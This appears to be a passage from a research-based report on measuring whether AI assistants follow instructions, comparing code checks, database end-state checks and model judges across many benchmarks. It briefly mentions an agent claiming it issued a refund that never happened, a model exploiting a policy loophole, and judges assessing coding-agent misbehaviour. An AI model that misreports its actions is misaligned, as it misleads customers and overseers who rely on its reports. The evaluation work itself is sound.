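A good answer may also pass a check because the model would have behaved that way without the rule. If the assistant's model rarely mentions refund dates anyway, the system prompt may have little effect on a high pass rate for the refund rule. This matters to the developer, though not to the customer, because a newer model that mentions refund dates more often might start breaking the rule.

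Huang, Que and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-IF*, tried to control for this in coding agents. They assembled 642 rules, drawing on the instruction files of public software projects, and placed 302 of them in 60 multi-turn programming tasks. Of those 302 rules, 256 received verdicts. Each task contained 25 to 35 rules, spread over the places where an agent finds its instructions, such as the system prompt, project files and the user's messages. Twelve models attempted every task three times, for a total of 2,160 runs.

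To find out how models behave by default, the researchers ran tasks on nine models without giving them the rule. If at least five models agreed, the researchers labelled the rule as matching the default, opposing it or neutral. They could recover this evidence for 287 rules. The remaining labels came from earlier manual decisions or had no clear origin. In the full library, 282 rules opposed the default and 115 matched it.

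They then calculated each model's accuracy on all the rules and on only those that opposed the default. Five of the twelve models show the range of results:

| Model | All rules | Rules that oppose the default | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.9% | 78.6% | 7.3 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 77.0% | 6.1 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.5% | 78.5% | 4.0 points |
| GLM-5.1 | 78.8% | 75.2% | 3.6 points |
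| Seed-2.0-Pro | 73.6% | 66.1% | 7.4 points |

All twelve models did worse on the rules that opposed their defaults, by an average of 5.8 points. Accuracy ranged from 72.1% to 85.9% on all rules and from 66.1% to 78.6% on the opposing rules. Claude Opus 4.7's 3.4-point lead over Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost disappeared on the opposing rules, although the benchmark isn't precise enough to separate models that rank next to each other.

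The 5.8-point difference understates how far the opposing rules differ from the rest, because the figure for all rules includes the opposing ones, which made up about 52% of the verdicts. The difference between the opposing rules and the remaining rules is roughly 5.8 / 0.48, or 12 points.

Part of the difference may come from difficulty, since a rule that goes against a model's habits could be harder to follow whether or not the model passes other rules by coincidence. Huang and colleagues used the runs without the rule to sort rules into groups, and didn't subtract the pass rate without each rule from the pass rate with it. The shop could make that comparison by running the same customer messages with and without the refund rule. If 95% of replies complied when the rule was in the prompt and 93% complied when it wasn't, the rule would account for only two percentage points.

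Code alone decided 13.3% of the verdicts, even though the tasks were in programming. A model judge helped decide the rest, and on a small sample its verdicts matched a different judge's only 62.1% of the time. The main finding also held on the verdicts that code decided alone, where all twelve models did worse on the opposing rules, by 13.1 points on average.

### Checking actions and end states

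Code can check more when an assistant acts as well as writes. Suppose the shop let its assistant issue refunds. The reply might say "I've refunded your order" when no refund had taken place. Anthropic distinguishes between what an agent says and the outcome, meaning the state of the system afterwards. To check the outcome, code can compare the shop's database before and after the conversation:

```
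check_refund(before, after, order, amount):
    new = refunds in after that are not in before
    pass if new is exactly one refund, for this order and amount,
         and the rest of the database is unchanged
    otherwise fail
```

This check avoids the problem of paraphrase because it doesn't depend on the wording of the reply. Code can also inspect the log of the assistant's actions. In Anthropic's example of a refund test, the assistant must verify the customer's identity, issue a refund of no more than $100 and send a confirmation.

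When an agent's reply and the database disagree, a check should rely on the database. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Veritas*, a system that writes checks automatically. They took a successful run of a banking task and removed the step in which the agent recorded that it had verified the customer's identity. One generated check accepted either a database record or a conversation in which the customer gave identity details, so it wrongly passed the altered run. A check that required the database record rejected the run.

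End-state checks can still be too lenient. The same researchers audited 146 airline and banking tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers. For each task, they ran the official check on the reference solution, equivalent solutions, a run that did nothing, and near-misses that skipped one step or got one detail slightly wrong.

On 89 tasks, the check gave the right verdict every time. On 33 others, it rejected the run that did nothing but accepted at least one near-miss, and it caught only 53% of near-misses on average. On the remaining 24, the correct solution left the database unchanged, so a run that did nothing passed the comparison. On 23 of these, that run received full marks because there was no other check. The shop would face the same problem with customers who aren't entitled to a refund, because the database looks the same whether the assistant explained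 the policy properly or never replied.

Some checks omit the detail that matters most. In another benchmark that Zhang, Bai and colleagues audited, a check on processed transactions compared five totals but ignored the customer on each transaction, so it gave full marks when every transaction was assigned to "unknown customer". Similarly, a check that only counted refunds would pass a refund sent to the wrong person.

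Most of the defects in that audit made the checks too lenient, while the software-revival study mostly found checks that were too strict. The difference may be partly due to how people look for defects. Developers usually investigate failures, which uncovers false fails, but have little reason to re-examine a pass. Zhang, Bai and colleagues found false passes by constructing wrong answers.

Carefully designed checks can have low error rates. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) tested its automatically generated checks on 1,200 cases whose correct verdicts were known. The checks accepted 3 of 800 invalid results and rejected 6 of 400 valid ones. These rates apply only to the kinds of mistake the researchers thought to include, and an agent may make others.

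An agent may also find a better solution than the developer expected. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench after finding a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result. This was a false fail if the airline would have honoured the loophole, because the check was then too narrow, but if the policy was badly written, the failure exposed a problem with the instruction.

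Logs are less reliable when a rule describes an action loosely. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) tested code that decided from an agent's log whether it had verified its work. The code counted repeated calls by an agent stuck in a loop as verification, and it agreed only weakly with a human reviewer (kappa 0.29). Human annotators agreed with each other no better, so the disagreement was at least partly due to the criterion. A rule to look up the order before replying is much easier to check because it names a specific action.

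## How model judges are set up, and which set-ups do better

A model judge can attempt questions that code can't answer, such as whether a reply apologises or who was at fault. To set one up, a developer decides what kind of verdict to ask for, what text to put in the prompt and how much guidance to give. Some of these decisions affect accuracy about as much as the choice of judge model does.

### Four designs

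A judge can choose between two answers, give one answer an overall score, work through a whole checklist in a single call (one request to the model), or decide one criterion per call. Suppose the shop uses code for the JSON and length rules and a judge for the other three:

| Design | Calls for 200 replies | What the shop learns |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between two answers | 400, with each pair in both orders | Which version's reply the judge prefers |
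| Overall score | 200 | Roughly how good each reply is |
| Whole checklist per call | 200 | Which of the three rules each reply broke |
| One criterion per call | 600 | Which of the three rules each reply broke |

*AutoChecklist* (2026), which describes a tool for writing and scoring checklists, uses "batch mode" to mean scoring a whole checklist in one call and "item mode" to mean scoring one question per call.

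As with human raters, a model judge's choice between two answers doesn't show whether either complies with the instructions. The choice may also depend on the order of the answers, because some judges favour the first and others the second. *REIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a large comparison of judges, therefore ran every pair in both orders and averaged the accuracy.

Turning an overall score into a pass or a fail requires a cut-off, which is often arbitrary. Yes-or-no verdicts on each rule need no cut-off, and the shop can use them to calculate each rule's pass rate.

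### A prompt for the apology rule

A prompt that asks about one criterion might look like this:

```
Decide whether a shop's reply to a customer follows one rule.
Ignore the reply's tone, its accuracy and all other rules.

Rule: apologise only if the company was at fault.

Under the rule, an apology accepts blame ("We're sorry we sent the wrong size"), so sympathy ("I'm sorry to hear that") doesn't count as one. The company was at fault if the order record shows a mistake by the shop or its courier. A complaint alone doesn't prove a mistake. The rule never requires an apology, so a reply without one passes.

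Customer's message: {message}
Order record: {order}
Reply to check: {reply}

First explain in a sentence or two whether the reply apologises and,
if it does, who was at fault. Quote the words you relied on.
Then write PASS, FAIL or CANNOT TELL. Write CANNOT TELL only if the
reply apologises and the record doesn't show who was at fault.
```

Two lines in this prompt set out the shop's policy decisions that sympathy isn't an apology and that the shop is responsible for its courier's mistakes. Human raters need to follow the same decisions, so the prompt and the raters' guidelines should change together.

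The judge explains its reasoning before giving a verdict, following a template in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026). The third verdict resembles an option in *Autorubric* (2026), which reserves it for cases that the judge can't determine. Without this option, the judge would have to guess when the order record is incomplete, and the shop wouldn't know which verdicts were guesses.

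The line saying that the rule never requires an apology is meant to prevent a known mistake. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* that GPT-5.4, when judging coding agents, often treated optional steps, or conditions that hadn't arisen, as requirements. A judge that makes this mistake might fail a reply for not apologising.

### A quality judge is not a compliance judge

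Asking a model judge how good a reply is may seem simpler, but it assumes that good replies follow the rules. *FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of this assumption. The benchmark builds instructions by adding one constraint at a time. For example, a request for five films becomes a request for five Chinese films, then for five Chinese films released before 1990.

The researchers sampled 100 cases, with answers from four models. Three experts decided whether each answer met all its constraints, and their majority verdict became the reference. A 2023 version of GPT-4 then judged the same answers with three different prompts:

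- One prompt showed how the instruction had grown, step by step, and asked for a yes or no on each added constraint. The judge agreed with the experts 88% of the time.
- Another left out the earlier steps, and agreement fell to 79%.
- The third was a general quality prompt that asked for a score from 0 to 10. The researchers counted any score above 5 as meeting all the constraints, and agreement was 67%.

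GPT-4 matched the experts' majority verdict 88% of the time. The experts agreed with each other 85% of the time, but that is a different measure, so the comparison doesn't show that GPT-4 was better than an expert.

With only 100 cases, the nine-point gap between the first two prompts could be partly luck. The 21-point gap between the first prompt and the quality prompt is much harder to attribute to luck, although a stricter cut-off might have narrowed it. The shop doesn't need to reproduce the step-by-step history, because its system prompt already lists the rules separately.

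More recently, Liu and colleagues tested the judge prompts of three benchmarks, including AlpacaEval, against a simple prompt that asks directly which of two answers is better and warns against some common biases. The table shows GPT-4o's agreement with human choices on two of their four datasets and on average across all four. In LLMBar-Adversarial, one answer follows the instruction and the other subtly departs from it. MTBench consists of conversations that graduate students compared.

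| Judge prompt | LLMBar-Adversarial | MTBench | Average of four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 84.5% | 79.8% | 85.7% |
| Arena-Hard's | 78.8% | 83.2% | 83.0% |
| WildBench's | 75.5% | 84.0% | 82.2% |
| AlpacaEval's | 70.2% | 83.7% | 81.1% |

All three benchmark prompts did better than the simple prompt on the conversations, and worse where the responses differed in how well they followed the instruction. The cause isn't certain because the prompts differ in several ways, but a prompt that is good at detecting general quality can evidently be worse at detecting when a response doesn't follow instructions.

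### One criterion or several per call

Peng and colleagues tested whether judges lose accuracy when they check several criteria at once. They used human-labelled judgements of research reports, which averaged 7,100 tokens (word fragments), and logs of coding agents, which averaged 49,400. Six models judged a fifth of the data.

On the reports, combining criteria in one call made little consistent difference. On the logs, every model did worse once a call contained four or five criteria, often by more than ten points. Evidence about a coding agent is scattered through its log, so the judge has to search a very long text again for each extra criterion. Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) also got better results with one criterion per call in *RubricEval*, on ordinary instruction-following answers.

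The shop's replies are at most 120 words long, so checking its three rules in one prompt might reduce accuracy only a little. But the apology rule needs the order record and the citation rule needs the policy, so a combined prompt would have to include both documents, each of which is irrelevant to at least one of the rules. A sensible test is to run the combined and separate prompts on the same labelled replies and keep the cheaper design if it is as accurate.

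### Showing the judge only the relevant passage

Irrelevant text can badly impair a model judge's performance. The best evidence comes from *LIFT*, a paper published in October 2026 by researchers at AI21 Labs, which introduces the benchmark LIFT-Bench. Each of its 784 tasks asks for a document on a topic. Most tasks supply an outline and set constraints for particular sections. For example, the section on an ice hockey tournament's history must be in German and use the word "tournament" at least three times. The remaining 180 tasks have no outline, and their constraints apply to the whole document.

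Code checks the headings, language, letter case, emojis and keyword counts. A judge checks the content, tables, lists and code samples. In tasks with an outline, following it earns 10% of the score and meeting all the other constraints earns 90%, so a document with perfect headings and empty sections scores badly.

The researchers tested 17 models. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 out of 1 on tasks with an outline and 0.71 on tasks without one. Kimi K3, which had the highest overall score, averaged 0.95 and 0.84. The number of constraints doesn't explain the gap, since tasks without an outline have far fewer. Nearly all the models also did worse on those tasks when the researchers compared only tasks with ten constraints or fewer. Conflicts between constraints may explain part of the gap, because the software that generates the tasks doesn't check all of a task's constraints against one another, and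 without an outline they all apply to the same text.

More constraints hurt weaker models. On short outlines, GPT-5 nano's score fell from 0.71 with the fewest constraints to 0.47 with the most, while GPT-5.5's fell only from 0.97 to 0.93.

LIFT-Bench's judge is Gemma-4-31B, a model with downloadable weights. It checks one constraint per call. The prompt contains the constraint, only the text it governs, and a short made-up request for the section. The judge gives a score from 1 to 5, and 4 or more is a pass.

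To test this design, people labelled 305 pairs of a constraint and a response, finding 227 compliant and 78 in violation. The researchers then compared the passage-only prompt with a more usual one, which contains the full original request and the whole document but still asks about a single constraint. They scored the judge by macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for compliance and violation. Each F1 score combines the share of true cases that the judge found with the share of its verdicts that were right. A judge that passed all 305 pairs would have a macro-F1 of 0.43. The balanced accuracies below are calculated from the published counts.

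| Judge | Text in the prompt | Compliant answers passed (of 227) | Violations caught (of 78) | Macro-F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Whole document | 205 | 4 | 0.444 | 48% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Whole document | 224 | 10 | 0.541 | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Relevant passage | 131 | 49 | 0.558 | 60% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Relevant passage | 221 | 33 | 0.730 | 70% |

Both judges passed almost everything when the prompt contained the whole document. Showing them only the passage raised macro-F1 by 11 points for Qwen and 19 for Gemma. Replacing Qwen with Gemma raised it by 10 points with the whole document and 17 with only the passage. Changing the prompt therefore helped slightly more than changing the model in this test, though the ranges overlap, and making both changes helped far more than making either alone.

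*LIFT* attributes the improvement to the judge no longer having to search a long document, where it fails mostly because it can't find the relevant text. Another possible cause is that the human labellers also saw only the passage. If a required point appeared in the wrong section, a judge with the whole document might pass it, while a person reading the right section would mark it missing. Both explanations are reasons to show the judge only the relevant passage when a rule applies to one passage.

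Even the best combination passed 45 of the 78 violations. By the earlier formula for comparing versions, its factor is 0.97 + 0.42 − 1, or about 0.4, so a true improvement of ten points would show up as only about four. The researchers deliberately balanced the sample between responses the Qwen judge had passed and ones it had failed, which made the sample hard, so the rates could be better on ordinary answers.

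For the shop, the long text is the policy document. Including only the clause that the reply cites would shorten the prompt, but the judge couldn't then check whether another clause fitted better unless the prompt also included the correct one.

### Adding a reference answer

An expert can also supply a complete reference answer for the judge to consult. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *HREF* on 1,752 pairs of answers, covering 11 kinds of task from brainstorming to summarising. Four people compared each pair without seeing the reference answer. Adding a human-written reference to the judge's prompt raised GPT-4's agreement with them from 59.4% to 62.6% and Llama-3.1-70B's from 66.2% to 67.9%, but lowered the smallest judge's from 58.7% to 56.8%. People agreed with each other 67.0% of the time.

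The averages hide large differences between tasks. For Llama-3.1-70B, a reference raised agreement from 64.8% to 73.0% on questions about a supplied text, but lowered it from 69.0% to 64.0% on fact checking. References seem most useful when there is roughly one right answer, although the fact-checking result doesn't fit that pattern.

Human-written references also helped judges more than references by GPT-4 Turbo did. Yet when the judges had to choose directly between a human's answer and a model's, all of them strongly preferred the model's.

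These experiments measured which answer people preferred, so they don't show how much a reference helps a judge assess compliance. For the shop's rules, a full reference reply may be unnecessary. The apology judge mainly needs a note of who was at fault, and the citation judge needs the right clause. An expert can record both in a few words. Without a full reply to compare against, a judge is also less likely to penalise different wording.

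### How detailed the instructions should be

Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, gave model judges three levels of instruction and compared their scores with human ones on eight datasets. The first prompt asked for a quality score from 1 to 5, the second added the name of a criterion such as "logicality", and the third also defined the criterion and described what deserved each score. The correlation between GPT-4 Turbo's scores and the human ones (where 1 is perfect) was 0.414 with the general prompt, 0.468 with the criterion's name and 0.469 with the full description.

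Naming the criterion helped. Adding a full description made almost no difference on average, though it helped with unusual criteria. On one set of stories, the average correlation across judges rose from 0.273 with the name alone to 0.340 with the description. For fluency, the correlation hardly changed, presumably because models have already learned what fluency means.

The shop's apology rule is more like the unusual criteria. A judge can't have learned from training whether this shop treats "I'm sorry to hear that" as an apology. Murugadoss and colleagues tested quality criteria rather than compliance, so their small average gain isn't a good reason to leave out definitions, though it is a reason to spend little time describing ordinary words or the points on a scale. In *LIFT*, adding a grading rubric to the passage-only prompt changed macro-F1 by at most one point.

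Adding examples to a judge's prompt may help more than adding further explanation. Lyu and colleagues got 68.4% agreement when the prompt contained both the guidelines and the examples they had given to human raters. With the same guidelines but no examples, agreement was 65.6%, slightly below the 66.3% they got with AlpacaEval's guidelines. The shop could add a few replies on which its raters had disagreed, along with the final verdicts, as long as it removed those replies from the test set.

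Telling a judge to be strict has unpredictable effects. Peng and colleagues tried a prompt that required each criterion to be explicitly and completely met. On the coding logs, it raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. Kimi K2.6 was the strongest of the six models in this comparison, so strong judges can be sensitive to the prompt too, although Peng and colleagues conclude that weaker models are more sensitive. The test covered only about 170 judgements of logs, and differences of a few points may be noise.

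### Elaborate procedures

Researchers have also proposed more complicated ways to reach a verdict, such as having several copies of a model debate it. Liu and colleagues compared 15 such procedures, using 25 open models from 2024 or earlier as judges. The simple prompt averaged 66.2% accuracy. The best procedure, in which the judge analyses each answer separately before comparing them, reached 67.9%. Debates reached about 62% and required several times as many calls.

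The choice of model mattered much more than the choice of procedure. Averaged over all 15 procedures, accuracy ranged from 50.3% for the smallest model, which is no better than guessing, to 84.2% for Llama-3.1-405B. Weaker models tended to gain more from a well-chosen procedure, but not nearly enough to match the stronger ones.

Asking judges for an explanation before the verdict slightly lowered average accuracy in these comparisons, to 65.6%, but Pan and colleagues found that it helped when judges checked single criteria. The apology prompt should probably still ask for one, because the explanation lets the shop see whether a wrong verdict came from misreading the reply or the order record.

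A simpler way to use extra calls is to run the same judge several times and take the majority verdict. Peng and colleagues found that this improved accuracy, more on the coding logs than on the reports, and that three to five votes gave most of the benefit. Voting removes only the errors that vary from run to run. If the prompt doesn't specify whether sympathy counts as an apology, a judge that misapplies the rule once will probably misapply it in every vote.

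## How often model judges are right about compliance

Published accuracy figures for model judges range from little better than chance to about 95%. Some of this range comes from differences between judge models, but much of it depends on which answers the researchers asked the judges to grade.

*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar, an early and deliberately difficult test for model judges. It contains 419 pairs of answers, and only one answer in each pair follows the instruction. In the 319 adversarial pairs, the wrong answer often looks better. To produce many of these, the researchers paired a weaker model's correct answer with a more polished answer to a similar but different instruction. They then dropped every pair on which most verdicts by ChatGPT-based judges were right.

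The best GPT-4 set-up chose correctly on 82.8% of the adversarial pairs, while experts agreed with each other on 95% of a small sample. Newer models do somewhat better; Wen and colleagues measured Gemini 3 Flash at 88.7%. But a developer usually needs to know whether one answer broke one rule, which three benchmarks from 2026 test more directly.

### Cases on which judges disagree

RubricEval, by Pan and colleagues, contains 3,486 judgements, each on whether one answer meets one criterion. The researchers selected and labelled them in three steps:

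1. Four judges (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and an experimental DeepSeek V3.2) marked each answer against its whole checklist. The researchers discarded every criterion on which all four agreed.
2. The same judges considered each remaining criterion separately. If they now agreed, the case joined the easy set, with their shared verdict as its label. This set has 2,034 cases.
3. For the other cases, two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the four judges' explanations and gave their own verdicts. If the two agreed, the case joined the hard set, which has 1,452 cases. If not, the researchers discarded it.

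The table gives balanced accuracy for some of the judges they tested:

| Judge | Easy cases | Hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not tested | 55.65% |
| GPT-4o | 84.41% | 55.97% |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.87% | 63.85% |
| GPT-5.1 | not tested | 72.28% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.55% | 75.89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not tested | 83.04% |
| o3 | not tested | 84.81% |

GPT-4o did barely better than guessing on the hard cases, but its error rate there can't be applied to ordinary answers, because the hard set contains only cases on which four capable judges disagreed. At least one of the four was wrong each time, so their average accuracy on these cases can't exceed 75%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the four, so the selection partly explains its low score. GPT-4o wasn't, but it may share some weaknesses with GPT-4.1.

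The comparison could also favour o3, which helped to set the labels. The advantage is probably modest, because DeepSeek-R1 helped to set them too and scored only 73.55%, and o3 was also the most accurate single judge when the researchers used human labels on a separate set of disputed cases. In a sample of 160 cases from both sets, RubricEval's labels matched human verdicts 85.0% of the time, so even a flawless judge would score well below 100%, and small differences between the best judges are weak evidence that one is more accurate.

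Pan and colleagues also compared judging a whole checklist in one call with judging one criterion per call. On a sample of easy and hard cases, with an explanation before each verdict, GPT-4.1's balanced accuracy was 70.44% with the checklist and 82.17% with single criteria. Qwen2.5-32B scored 69.90% and 77.38%.

These gaps are probably larger than the true ones. The easy set contains cases where judges disagreed when they marked the whole checklist but agreed when they marked one criterion at a time, and the agreed verdicts became the labels. The set therefore favours single-criterion judging, especially for GPT-4.1, which helped to supply the labels. On the hard cases alone, single-criterion judging was better by about four points for GPT-4.1 and five for Qwen2.5-32B.

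The choice of judge can change a product's reported pass rate by more than that. The researchers had three judges grade the same answers from a small Qwen model. When the judges graded whole checklists without explanations, GPT-5.1 passed 55% of the constraints and GPT-4o passed 80%. When they graded single criteria with explanations, the three judges' pass rates still ranged from 62% to 74%. If the shop changed its judge and its assistant's prompt at the same time, it couldn't tell which change had moved the score.

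Judges also make mistakes on constraints that code could often check. For example, GPT-4o was right on 61.3% of criteria about the order of items, and o3-mini on 89.3%.

### Violations that judges miss

For IF-RewardBench, Wen and colleagues collected 842 instructions and 6,011 answers from 16 models. All the answers to a given instruction come from the same model, so a judge gains little by favouring models that write better. People labelled most of the constraints, and code checks some of the rest. The judges checked each answer against a list of constraints, and a separate group of people did the same for comparison.

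The table gives F1 scores for constraints that the answers met and for those they violated. The last column measures how well a judge's verdicts rank several answers to the same instruction, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

| Judge | F1, met constraints | F1, violations | Ranking correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 |
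| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 0.525 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 | 0.395 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.845 | 0.335 | 0.238 |

The scores for met constraints overstate how well the judges perform. The answers met about 75% of the constraints, so a judge that passed everything would score roughly 0.85 on met constraints and zero on violations. Llama 3.3 70B scores no higher than that on met constraints. The scores for violations distinguish the judges much more clearly.

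People also had trouble judging violations. The gap between Gemini 3 Pro's score on violations and the human score is smaller than the gap between the human score and a perfect one, although ambiguous constraints may account for some of the latter. The best models of late 2026 are newer than any judge in the table and would probably do better.

The violations a model judge misses matter most to a developer because people rarely re-examine answers that passed. A customer may be the first to notice, for example, that an answer promised a refund when the instructions prohibited it.

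Suppose the shop's new prompt causes the assistant to promise a refund date in two of 200 test replies, and the judge catches half of all violations. If its misses are independent, the judge has a one-in-four chance of missing both, and the shop will then release the prompt. But the misses may not be independent. A judge that doesn't recognise "before the weekend" as a promise may miss every reply that uses the phrase, however many replies the shop tests.

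Judges did particularly badly when the system prompt and the user's request conflicted. IF-RewardBench gives the system prompt priority, but when judges compared two answers overall, most tended to prefer the one that obeyed the user. On these conflicting instructions, the ranking correlation was −0.474 for DeepSeek V3.2, worse than random choice, and only 0.161 for Gemini 3 Flash. The shop could realistically face this problem when a customer demands a refund date that the system prompt forbids, because a judge asked which of two replies is better may choose the one with the date.

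Asking a judge whether a reply breaks the refund rule should avoid much of this problem. When given a list of constraints to check, the stronger judges did about as well on instructions with system prompts as on other instructions.

Wen and colleagues also found that judges did worse on answers from stronger models, probably because those answers were better and more alike. A judge that was accurate on the old assistant's replies may therefore be less accurate after the shop switches to a better model.

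### Whether a judge repeats its verdict

MCJudgeBench, by Lee and colleagues, tests judges' consistency as well as their accuracy in labelling 653 constraints as met, partly met or violated. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate judge, at 85.8%. A judge that always chose "met" would be right 85.0% of the time, because the answers fully met 555 of the constraints. But that judge would score only about 0.31 on macro-F1, which here gives the three labels equal weight, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.598.

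The researchers then ran the same prompt five times with random variation switched on. In separate tests with that variation turned down, they rearranged the judge's prompt, for example by listing the constraints in a different order, and paraphrased or reorganised the answers. These changes shouldn't affect the verdict, and people checked that each altered answer still deserved the same labels.

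| Judge | Verdict varied across five identical runs | Verdict changed with a rearranged prompt | Verdict changed with an altered answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | 2.9% | 5.7% | 4.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning | 5.2% | 6.2% | 4.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reasoning | 6.6% | 2.9% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 14.7% | 8.6% | 7.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.4% | 10.5% | 4.5% |

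The first column isn't directly comparable with the others because a verdict has more chances to change across five runs than in a single comparison. Any two identical runs of GPT-5.2 disagreed on 7.4% of constraints, slightly less than the 8.6% that changed when the researchers rearranged its prompt.

Rearranging the prompt or altering the answer changed some verdicts from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, usually at similar rates. The shop's overall pass rate might therefore hardly move even though many individual verdicts changed. If 5% of verdicts changed, that would be about 50 across the shop's 1,000 constraints. Someone comparing the lists of failures from before and after a prompt change would find replies on the new list that were no worse than before. Keeping the judge's prompt fixed removes one cause of these changes in verdict.

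A judge can give the same verdict every time and still be wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning varied least across identical runs, but its macro-F1 was 0.585, compared with 0.637 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning. Turning on reasoning raised Haiku's accuracy from 82.2% to 84.8%, but the share of constraints on which its verdict varied also rose, from 2.9% to 14.1%.

### Why other tests report better results

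In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of long conversations and tested four possible judges for it. The judges were right on 91.5% to 94.9% of answers. They recognised at least 98% of violations but only 85% to 91% of compliant answers, the reverse of the pattern in IF-RewardBench.

How the researchers produced the answers probably explains both results. They gave Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 a task and a constraint, then told each model to write one answer that met the constraint and one that broke it. A model told to break a rule against using pronouns can fill its answer with them, which is much easier to spot than the one pronoun a model might include by mistake while trying to follow the rule.

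The researchers labelled each answer by what they had told the model to do and checked only a subset by hand. Some supposedly compliant answers may therefore have contained violations, and a judge that caught them would have been marked wrong. The constraints were also unusually clear, because the researchers had kept only those on which three judges agreed in at least 70% of contexts. Those three were among the four judges they later tested.

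Purpura and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini as the judge for their benchmark, MOSAIC. On 250 answers, its agreement with two experts was 0.82 and 0.83, compared with 0.94 between the experts. The researchers call this highly reliable, but few answers in the benchmark contain violations for the judge to find. The judge passed about 94% of answers, averaged over the eight constraints it judged and the seven models tested. It passed almost every answer on constraints such as having a clear purpose and avoiding contradictions.

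If 0.82 is raw agreement and the 250 answers resembled the rest, the judge marked only about 6% of them as non-compliant but disagreed with the first expert on 18%. In at least two-thirds of those disagreements, then, the judge must have passed an answer that the expert failed. This may be partly because the judge scored answers from 1 to 10 and the researchers counted a 5 as compliance.

In a third test, reported in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 judges assess whether ordinary answers met IFEval's constraints, then compared their verdicts with the results of IFEval's checking code. Agreement ranged from 81% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 91% for GPT-5. The shop has little reason to accept an error rate of about 10% on word counts and forbidden keywords when it can check them with code.

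The favourable results are compatible with the poor ones. Pan and colleagues started with 20,685 criteria, of which about 7% ended up in the hard set and 10% in the easy set. A judge that was right on 56% of the hard cases, 84% of the easy ones and 97% of the rest would be right about 93% of the time overall, which is within SEQUOR's range. The 97% is an assumption, but it is close to how often the four judges' unanimous verdicts matched human labels.

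A judge could therefore be right about most of the shop's replies and still do little better than chance on the difficult ones, such as a reply that says "I'm sorry to hear that". If most violations are of this kind, the judge won't be much help in finding them, even if its overall accuracy is high.

### Order effects

Researchers measure order effects by showing a judge each pair of answers in both orders. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges each compared 1,200 pairs of summaries and had to choose a winner. GPT-OSS-120B picked a different winner when the order was reversed on 24% of pairs, and DeepSeek V3.1 did so on 53%. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in answers, found that eight judges gave inconsistent verdicts after a swap 31.4% of the time on average.

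Judges differ in which position they favour and by how much. In another test on summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) found 794 pairs on which Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever answer came second, even when the order was swapped, and only one on which it chose whichever came first. DeepSeek V4 Flash had little overall preference for either position.

Stronger models are usually less affected by the order of the answers. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far each of 21 judges was from choosing the first answer 50% of the time. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 for Qwen3-8B. The researchers had predicted that three newer reasoning models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, would all be below 5 points, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro was, at 3.8. This measure can miss contradictions, since a judge may favour the first answer in some pairs and the second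 in others, and these preferences can cancel out.

The order in which a judge sees two answers may matter less when one clearly fails to follow the instruction. On LLMBar's adversarial pairs, even the 2023 version of GPT-4 with a plain prompt picked the same answer in both orders 89% of the time.

A model judge that changes its choice when two options are presented in the opposite order may still have identified the relevant difference between them. *Tampered ML* (2026) had judges compare original machine-learning research designs with versions that contained a planted flaw. When Claude Opus 4.6 chose the original in only one of the two orders, its explanation for that choice identified the flaw 92.0% of the time, according to another model. Reading the explanations for both orders can therefore be more useful than recording a tie.

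The shop can avoid this kind of order effect by asking the judge about one reply at a time. If a prompt contains several rules, their order may still affect some verdicts, as rearranging the prompts did in MCJudgeBench.

### Leniency

Many judges are more likely to pass a violation than to fail a compliant answer. For example, most judges in MCJudgeBench labelled partly met constraints as fully met more often than they labelled them correctly.

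Judges make similar mistakes when they assess agents that operate phones. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that they sometimes passed an agent that had completed only part of a task or had ignored a condition such as "nearest" or "cheapest". Judges can also miss evidence in a long record, which may be why those in *LIFT* did better when given only the relevant passage. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), three judges agreed well with people on narrower questions about coding agents, such as whether an agent had left its environment intact, but struggled to judge whether an agent had followed its instructions, which required tracking every action in a long log.

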